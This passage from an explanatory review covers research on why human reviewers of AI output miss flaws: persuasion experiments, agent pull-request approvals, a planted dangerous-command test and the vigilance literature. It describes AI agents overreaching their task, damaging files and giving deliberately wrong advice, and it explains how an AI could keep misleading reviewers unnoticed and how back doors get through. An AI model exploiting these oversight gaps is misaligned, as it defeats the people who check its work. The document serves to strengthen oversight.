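Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants when its record was helpful and 55% when it was mixed. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and they sometimes defended a correct answer with invented facts, so being right may have done little to increase participants'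 trust in them.

Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, they sided with it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. The AI's figure rose only to 90% when it had a perfect record, and Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is "lost rather than gained".

The starting figure is probably inflated, because the AI argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last ones. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a helpful record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. So a good record probably adds some trust, but people already have most of that trust before the AI has any record.

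### What five conversations with students can't settle

Participants held all five conversations in one sitting, and in the first experiment the conversations averaged little more than a minute. Five trials can't show whether people who hadn't learned to distrust the AI after four errors would do so after fifty. The researchers offered no reward for accuracy, so participants had little reason to resist a plausible argument. The adults in the fourth experiment responded to feedback, but that experiment had no comparison group without feedback. The evidence that distrust fails to develop without feedback therefore comes entirely from psychology students at one American university.

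Expertise might help reviewers resist persuasion, but these experiments provide little evidence that it does. Students who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it. However, only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this result is weak evidence about professionals. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

The design also removed a clue that professionals often have, which is whether an adviser agrees with what they already know. Jones and colleagues cite older experiments in which people learned how good an adviser was without feedback, partly by using this clue. It couldn't help participants in the new experiments, because the researchers chose the first four questions so that participants were confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. An adviser who contradicted them was therefore as likely to be right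 as wrong.

The results are probably too pessimistic about experts who review work they understand well. For example, an experienced code reviewer who is usually right when confident could learn a lot about whether to trust an AI from how often it contradicts them. The results fit better when reviewers can't judge the AI's work independently.

### Paying people to be right

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested feedback together with money. They study "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

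In the first experiment, some participants worked alone and others could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short rationale. Participants with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, yet they were more confident overall than those who worked alone.

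The third experiment, with 450 people, is the most relevant to learned distrust. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got neither bonuses nor feedback.

| When participants consulted the AI | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
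| Rejected its right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the group averages. They suggest that participants became much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which is what an organisation would want from its reviewers. If participants had simply become more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more of its right answers too.

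The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the bonuses. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the AI, and accuracy on that puzzle was 64.2% with bonuses and feedback and 42.4% without. That difference of about 22 points is larger than the 15-point difference on puzzles where the AI was wrong. Participants who got bonuses and feedback may have worked harder on every puzzle without learning anything about the AI in particular.

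Combining bonuses with feedback also left most of the problem in place. Participants still followed the AI's wrong answers more often than they rejected them. Among those who consulted it at least twice, accuracy was about 44 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 50 points without bonuses and feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) likewise reports that wrong advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

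### A month with a reliable AI

These experiments each took place in a single session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for a month, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. The study recruited 105 adults in the US and UK and analysed data from the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

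In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new items alone. Half of the discussed items were fake. The researchers had already removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so it argued for the correct answer.

Accuracy was about 21 points higher after the discussions than before them. But on the new items that participants judged alone afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0. They missed more fakes, while their accuracy on real items stayed about the same. This is Ben's pattern from the earlier example, a lower hit rate with an unchanged false alarm rate. Over the month, a measure of how often participants agreed with the chatbot in conversation rose from 20.9% to 28.5%.

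This looks like growing dependence, but the evidence is mixed. Accuracy on the items that participants judged before talking to the chatbot fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. If their skills had declined, this accuracy should have clearly fallen too. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or fatigue within each session contributed to the larger drop. Ordinary tiredness would have affected the first session as well, but people may have grown bored with the study by the third. No group did the same task without the AI, so we can't tell whether boredom contributed.

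The study also could not test whether people learn to distrust a misleading AI, because its AI was reliable. Agreeing more often with a chatbot that is always right is sensible. But the study does give a reason for caution about asking reviewers whether their own judgment is still good. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as initial sceptics who came to credit the AI with teaching them, yet over that month the group as a whole got no better at judging news without the AI.

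Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, report that people recover more slowly after repeated manipulation, which would be nearly the opposite of learned distrust. Their 120 participants each completed twelve tasks with a chatbot that sometimes used tactics such as appeals to authority or false urgency. The effects reportedly faded 28% more slowly in people who had had three or more manipulative interactions. However, the researchers derived their recovery rates from a mathematical model adapted from epidemiology. They describe a single session of about 40 minutes and don't explain how they measured anyone a day or a week later, so their claim about lasting effects has very weak support.

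### Why reviewers seldom learn of the errors they accept

The students in the feedback groups always learned the truth within moments. Jones and colleagues point out that this is unusual. People mostly ask an AI about things they don't already know, and evidence about the answer may come late, have several possible causes or never come.

How much feedback reviewers get depends on the job. Someone who lets an agent delete the wrong folder may find out within minutes. A code reviewer may hear about a bug three months later, when a dozen other changes could have caused it. A rater who prefers the worse of two answers about contract law will probably never learn of the mistake.

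The feedback reviewers get is also lopsided. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of them flawed, and catches 60% of the flawed ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer approves 890 outputs, including 8 flawed ones. If only 2 of those flaws are ever discovered, 888 of the approvals look correct. The reviewer also rejects 110 outputs, 98 of them sound. Those mistakes are much easier to discover, because somebody wanted the output and will ask what was wrong with it. The reviewer therefore hears about far more wrongful rejections than wrongful approvals, and the obvious lesson is to reject less.

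An AI could therefore regularly mislead a reviewer without losing their trust, even if the reviewer is neither gullible nor tired. More months of the same work wouldn't correct this, and the third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests they could make it worse if the reviewer keeps receiving confirmation that the AI was right.

For the same reason, telling reviewers whether a random sample of their decisions was correct may not help much. In this example, more than 99% of the approvals were correct, so a sample of 100 would contain about one wrongful approval. Reviewers need to see the errors they let through, and organisations can arrange this by planting known errors, as airports do for their baggage screeners.

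## Studies of people approving AI agents' work over time

If reviewers mostly hear that their approvals were right, they should approve more often as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. Coding agents submit changes there as pull requests, and reviewers can approve them, ask for changes or just comment.

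The team used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests to popular projects from January to July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these requests, 11,429 reviews in all, and split each person's reviews into early and late halves. Approvals made up 30.1% of the early reviews and 36.8% of the late ones. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

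### How much approval rose

Yu and colleagues also report a larger increase when they pooled the reviews and sorted them into tenths by how many the reviewer had already done. Approval rose 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last.

The paired figure of 6.7 points is safer because it compares each person's late reviews with their own early ones. The typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, while 52 people had done 50 or more, so heavy reviewers may account for most of the later tenths. For example, if one person approves 20% of 10 pull requests and another approves 45% of 100, both at a steady rate, approval averages 32.5% over each person's first ten reviews and 45% after that, though neither person's rate has changed.

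However, much of the difference between the two figures may come from comparing tenths in one and halves in the other. The first and last tenths are further apart in experience than the two halves, so a steady trend produces a larger rise between them. Averaging the first five tenths and the last five gives a rise of 7.4 points, close to the paired result.

Reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. The team also collected reviews of human-written pull requests in the same repositories, where approval fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The fall is less certain than the rise, because *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, describes approval of human code as showing no directional change. But a general loss of strictness would have raised approval of human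 code, and neither analysis found a rise.

These percentages are shares of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who approves a change after two comments has an approval rate of 33%, while one who approves it after a single comment has a rate of 50%. Some of the rise could therefore come from shorter discussions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) counted pull requests in five repositories over the first half of 2025. Reviewers other than the author approved the agents' requests less often than human ones (35% versus 53%).

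### Habituation, better code or too much work

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approval, mainly because reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines of code) fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rose the most tended to cut their comments the most. The team argues that reviewers who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more but inspect its code as thoroughly as before.

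I don't

 see any problems is roughly what an approval means, so approvals naturally carry fewer comments than other reviews. Suppose approvals carried none at all and every other review carried 1.4 on average. The rise in approval from 27.9% to 42.4% would then cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is nearly the whole decline. That is the extreme case, since some approvals do carry comments, but part of the fall in comments is probably the rise in approvals counted a second time. Less inspection can also be a form of recalibration.

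In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues found no clear decline in the comments that reviewers did write. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, with no reliable loss of technical detail or variety of vocabulary. This pattern would appear if reviewers approved more changes unread but checked the rest as carefully as before, or if their agents had begun to write better code.

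Neither study measured code quality, and the agents received updates during 2025. To separate the effect of experience from that of time, the team fitted a model to each reviewer's decisions and found that approval followed the number of earlier reviews more than the date. But the review count and the date rise together for any one person, and a model can hardly distinguish their effects with 17 reviews.

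Other research gives some reason to doubt that agents had earned more trust than people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests received a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in the AIDev data and concluded that merging was not a reliable sign of quality. Agents introduced bugs less often than signs of poor design, but the bugs were often severe. These results don't track quality over time, so the agents' code could have been improving throughout the period while still needing more repairs than human code.

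Workload is the other rival explanation. The median time between a pull request being opened and being reviewed grew from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late halves. This time includes waiting as well as reading, so the increase probably means reviewers had longer queues.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how code review changed as queues grew at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The volume of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment in review fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while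 approvals without comment roughly doubled.

The share of reviews with a comment can fall even if reviewers remain just as responsive to flaws. Suppose someone comments on three changes a month and approves five others without comment. If the silent approvals double to ten while the comments stay at three, the share drops from 38% to 23%.

The company's rates of reverted changes and follow-up fixes stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But these measures miss flaws that nobody has found yet. Automated reviewers were also checking 84% of pull requests by the end, and they may have caught some of what people missed.

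All three explanations probably contributed to the rise that Yu and colleagues found. It is fairly clear that people approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience, but not whether they also missed more flaws. To test that, a researcher would have to plant flaws in both the early and late work each person reviews, make them equally hard to spot, and track the person's workload.

### One planted dangerous command

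Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that used planted dangerous commands, though only within single sessions. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

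Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. It looks like habituation or a vigilance decrement, but testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, or their tasks may have generated more routine prompts. Such differences could explain some of the drop unless the timing of the command was randomized.

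It is also unclear whether testers later in a session were worse at recognising danger or just readier to approve, because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for them. If testers early in a session rejected 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 0.9. Later testers with the same d′ would block 5% of dangerous commands if they rejected only 0.5% of harmless ones. A change in criterion could therefore explain the whole decline. After dozens of harmless prompts, a tester has some reason to expect another, and the low-prevalence effect may also have contributed.

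The testers also had nothing real at stake. They weren't working on their own code, and some may have assumed that a bad command could do no harm in a test environment. Developers would probably block more than 13.6% of such commands on their own machines, but the test didn't measure how many more. The low stakes are a better explanation for the poor overall result than for the decline.

Anthropic published the test to support a new default, in which an automated check screens commands in the user's place, and reported that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had already blamed careless approvals on approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but it is a reason for someone with no product to promote to repeat the test.

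People did much better in an independent experiment with different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and wrongly refused about 6% of those the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

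Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. More than a third of Yan's actions were overreach, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. The overreach was also partly a matter of taste. For example, 88% of these participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Still, the result suggests that people who approve an agent's actions don't inevitably miss most of the bad ones.

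### What users approve in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. The 97% figure also excludes people who have turned the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

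The contrast with plans is more informative, because users who had come to agree with everything would approve plans as well. Habituation to one kind of prompt fits the figures better, since plans come up less often and vary more. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not evidence that people notice dangerous plans.

Developers' accounts are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. Most (76.6%) said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain more privileges. If they do, they are sensibly saving their attention for the requests that matter. However,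 people are bad at noticing their own inattention, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who had become less careful is higher than a third.

Reviewers would approve some dangerous actions even if they paid full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a reviewer can't tell from the command alone whether the script is safe, even on their first prompt.

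### Experienced users who approve more and interrupt more

Fewer approvals by hand might mean that users have given up on oversight, or that they have found another way to do it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among newer users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

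Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and it suggests that not every automatic approval is a lapse.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons mostly concern usefulness rather than safety. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more intervention, as Anthropic acknowledges. And an interruption can come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file that has no backup.

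The comparison has the same weakness as the pooled tenths in the GitHub study. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. They may have been unusually comfortable with automation from the start, so the figures don't show that a typical user would change in the same way.

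### Why active checking still misses flaws

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how people check an agent's code. In the laboratory, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a defect the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

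Most participants did try to check the silently flawed programs. Their efforts failed at different points, as the following counts show.

| Stage reached | Silently flawed programs (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Participant did more than run the supplied tests | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
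| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two with less targeted methods, for a total of 28. In one task, the program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not.

Participants seldom seemed to know when they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 programs whose defects they left in place, and they spent about half as long on these programs as on the ones they fixed (5.8 minutes versus 10.8). An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they are still checking properly might therefore get reassuring answers from people who are missing most of the flaws.

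Programming skill helped reviewers fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that reviewers don't become good at catching an agent's errors just by using agents a lot.

Performance improved from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three programs did. This fits the earlier experiments in which feedback helped people resist bad advice. But every participant got feedback, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

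A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. If one success is enough to restore trust, an occasional obvious failure will do little to keep reviewers alert in a deployment where 98% of outputs are sound. However, the 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as only suggestive.

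As in the experiments on persuasion, people in this one missed many flaws even before a long deployment could reduce their vigilance. Two thirds of the programs were flawed, a far higher share than most reviewers face, yet participants left most of the silent defects in place. Any later decline in vigilance would lower a detection rate that was already low.

### Persuasion and preference ratings

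Agents' pull requests usually come with a description of the change, and participants in the laboratory could ask the agent about its code. But none of these studies varied whether reviewers saw the agent's explanation, so we can't calculate a persuasion gap or tell whether it grew.

Anthropic's test hints that persuasion may add little in some jobs. The company mentions no argument for the planted command. If there was none, 86% of testers accepted the command without being persuaded, so even a perfect argument could have raised acceptance by only 14 points, or about 5 points after 50 prompts. An AI has little need to persuade a reviewer who approves nearly everything, but persuasion could matter much more where reviewers still read what they approve.

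These studies also concern code and agents' actions, and none follows paid preference raters over months. Heavy workloads and repetitive tasks could affect raters in similar ways, but a rater choosing between two answers often has nothing to run or test. Developers could check for drift by giving raters some of the same pairs of answers in the first month and the sixth, without telling them which pairs were repeats. Because the answers would be identical, better models could not explain a change in a rater's choices.

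## Laboratory experiments on rare targets and long watches

Researchers can't use records of real reviewing to separate the effects of boredom, the rarity of flaws and improvements in the AI, because all three change together. In the laboratory, psychologists control how many targets appear and how hard they are to see. The experiments on long watches and rare targets include no AI and no arguments, so they concern the flaws reviewers might miss before anyone tries to persuade them.

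### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, even though the observers were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and Norman Mackworth built a "clock test" in which people watched a pointer move in steps and reported occasional double steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

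Many later experiments with other tasks found the same decline. According to a 1974 review by Teichner, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, the decline can start within the first few minutes.

According to the historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second pauses every five minutes helped markedly. An organisation can therefore probably reduce the decline more by scheduling breaks than by reminding reviewers to pay attention.

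Detection suffers more when items arrive quickly, when targets are faint or brief, when people can't predict when or where one will appear, and when the task loads memory. The evidence on complexity is inconsistent. People who monitored three displays got worse from the first target onwards. In other experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours missed targets throughout but showed little or no decline.

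Most reviewers of AI outputs work under easier conditions than Mackworth's observers did. His double step was over in a moment, whereas an approval prompt or a code change stays on the screen until someone deals with it, so a code reviewer who daydreams for a minute can still check the change afterwards. The vigilance decrement should matter most to someone who watches an agent's actions live and has to intervene in time.

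### Why attention fades during a watch

Researchers traditionally blamed the decline in vigilance on underload: the task is so monotonous that people withdraw from it and respond automatically, or start thinking about something else. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that people did worse on less demanding tasks than when doing two tasks at once, and that they reported more off-task thoughts as a session went on.

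The resource-depletion account holds that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it. Grier (2003) points to studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as tedious but mentally very demanding. Depletion also explains why performance drops more in tasks that use working memory, a pattern that *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes in several experiments.

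The two accounts imply different changes to a reviewer's job. If underload is the problem, reviewers need more variety or something more active to do, but if their attention is depleted, extra activity could make the decrement worse. Breaks should help either way, so their success doesn't show which account is right. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) lists the cause of the decrement among the field's central open questions, even after more than 75 years of research.

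Researchers have also disagreed since 1963 about whether people lose sensitivity during a watch or just become more reluctant to report a target. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a rise in the criterion (how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target), while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). Their tasks differed in pace, and some early researchers concluded that slow tasks mostly raise the criterion and fast ones also reduce sensitivity. More recent work favours a change in the criterion. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reach that conclusion for a task requiring continuous responses.

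People may also stop looking for a while. Their scores then look as if their criterion had risen and their sensitivity had fallen, like those of the reviewer in the earlier example who approves one output in four unread.

The National Academies suggest that people might become more conservative about reporting targets during a watch because they learn how rare targets are. If so, part of the apparent loss of attention is an adjustment to the base rate, which a break wouldn't undo.

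### Missing more targets when they are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity by having participants search for a target in images somewhat like airport X-rays. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) gives the miss rates as 7% when half of the images contained a target, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. Participants hardly ever reported a target that wasn't there.

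The miss rate rose fourfold when targets were rare, but participants missed fewer targets in total. In 1,000 images, a 7% miss rate on 500 targets gives 35 misses, and a 30% miss rate on 10 targets gives 3. Had the miss rate stayed at 7%, they would have missed fewer than one of the 10. If reviewers of AI outputs responded the same way, making flaws 50 times rarer would reduce the number that get past them by a factor of about 12 rather than 50.

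Researchers have proposed two mechanisms, which can operate together, to explain why people miss rare targets. One is a shifted criterion. When targets are rare, people need an object to look more like a target before they report it, so they may look straight at a target and dismiss it. The other is early quitting. After many empty images, people stop searching each image sooner and may never look at the target.

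*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) shows signs of both a shifted criterion and less thorough searching. In the experiment, 141 students looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. When the share of displays with a T went from 50% to 10%, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40%, and the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. These averages give a d′ of about 2.3 at the higher share and 2.4 at the lower one, while c rises from about 0.9 to 1.5, which looks like a shifted criterion. But the students also gave up sooner on displays without a T, after 4.9 seconds instead of 6.5, and they can't have searched as thoroughly in a quarter less time.

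Eye-tracking helps distinguish the mechanisms. More than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at directly, according to studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. An organisation could check whether its code reviewers opened the file that contained a missed flaw. If they hadn't opened it, lowering their criterion for reporting flaws wouldn't have helped.

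### Whether people can correct their misses

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed a less worrying explanation for these misses. After hundreds of images without a target, people press "absent" out of habit and realise a moment too late that a target was there. If so, they should be able to correct many of their misses.

Twenty young adults searched for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

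| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed most of the misses at the lowest target rate, and 94% of corrections reversed a miss rather than a false alarm. Participants who couldn't make corrections slowed down after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them about the error. This also suggests that they sometimes noticed their misses.

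Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect on errors when people can correct them, but their experiment was too small to show this. Even after corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. With ten people in the group, the increase could be chance or a real effect.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) did not get the same result when they allowed corrections in a search of more realistic luggage images; people still missed many rare targets. Peltier and Becker couldn't replicate the finding either, and conclude that corrections do not eliminate the effect. Perhaps people make more slips of the finger when the objects are easy to recognise and the images go by quickly, as in the original experiment, where responses took less than three seconds on average.

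Quick approvals of an agent's commands resemble that experiment more than careful code review does. A short delay before a command runs, with a button to cancel it, might let users catch some slips with little inconvenience. It would not help a user who never read the command, or who read it and thought it was fine.

Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that results from such fast searches apply to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They cited a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which rarity had no clear effect on radiologists' accuracy. Later studies did find an effect among working radiologists and airport screeners, so slower, expert work does not guarantee protection against it.

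### Very rare targets and loosely defined ones

Laboratory experiments seldom use targets rarer than 1%, because participants would have to search thousands of images to find a few. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Across millions of searches, detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for 92% of the variation between items.

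The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched bags for 78 forbidden items. Players found the 30 items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. People played for fun, and the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, but a few hard-to-recognise items are unlikely to explain such a regular pattern.

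The effect here came from the rarity of the particular item. Players came across forbidden items of some kind far more often than any one ultra-rare item. Reviewers of AI could be in the same position. Say that 990 of every 1,000 flawed code changes contain ordinary bugs and 10 contain a deliberate back door (a hidden way for an attacker to get in). A reviewer who catches 92% of the bugs and 27% of the back doors has an overall hit rate of 91%. That figure would reassure a manager, even though most of the back doors get through. A test with seeded errors would also miss the problem unless it included the rare kinds.

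Reviewers also rarely know exactly what they are looking for. In *How did I miss that?*, a study of how radiologists overlook unexpected findings, people looked for specific objects and for anything in a broader category. When the two types of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific ones and 23% of the categorical ones. When only a fifth of the targets were categorical, they missed 5% of the specific ones and 37.5% of the categorical ones. The experiment had only twelve observers, but the difference was very large. "Anything wrong with this program" is a much broader category than any in the experiment, so a checklist of specific dangers might help reviewers find them, but it might also draw attention away from everything that isn't on the list.

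### Individual differences and practice with frequent targets

Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. In a study by Schwark and colleagues, three of 40 participants found none and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker found that five measures together explained 52% of the variation in their students' accuracy: performance when targets were common, visual working memory, vigilance, control of attention and introversion.

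Most of the predictive power came from performance with common targets, which had a correlation of 0.67 with performance on rare ones. Introverts did slightly better than extraverts, but this is a poor basis for hiring reviewers. The first result is more useful, because it means an employer can test candidates on a short set of items with many flaws instead of making them read thousands of sound ones. It is unknown whether such a test predicts who will still be watchful after six months, because the students did everything in a single sitting.

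Accuracy correlated even more closely with search time. Students who searched longer before deciding that a target was absent found more of the rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79. The participants who left defects in an agent's code had also spent less time on those programs. Review time is easy to record, so a drop could serve as an early warning, though reviewers might also speed up because they have become more skilled.

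Madhavan and colleagues at Old Dominion and Carnegie Mellon universities tested whether practice with frequent targets prepares people for rarer ones. Students looked for improvised weapons, such as metal tools and sharp glass, in X-ray images shown for four seconds each. They practised on 400 images, with feedback, and a weapon appeared in all, half or a fifth of the images, depending on the group. Everyone then took a test in which a fifth of the images had a weapon.

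When the test used the same weapons as the practice, the type of practice made no clear difference to sensitivity or criterion. The results with new weapons follow, with d′ and c calculated here from the group averages.

| Practice images with a weapon | Hit rate on new weapons | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 42% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 56% | 19% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 48% | 17% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

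Students who practised only on images with weapons became readier to report a weapon, but no better at telling weapons from harmless objects. In 100 test images, they found about 5 more weapons than students who had practised with weapons in 20% of images, and raised about 20 more false alarms. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same number of weapons in each type of practice, the hit rates no longer differed reliably, but the students who had practised only on images with weapons still raised the most false alarms.

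This need not count against such practice, because a reviewer who has become too reluctant to reject should reject more readily if a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm. Wolfe and colleagues got a similar result in 2007, when they tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. According to Peltier and Becker, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate, and those bursts also raised false alarms. Madhavan and colleagues gave their test straight after the practice, so we can't tell from their results how soon a reviewer would need another burst.

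### When people widen their idea of a flaw

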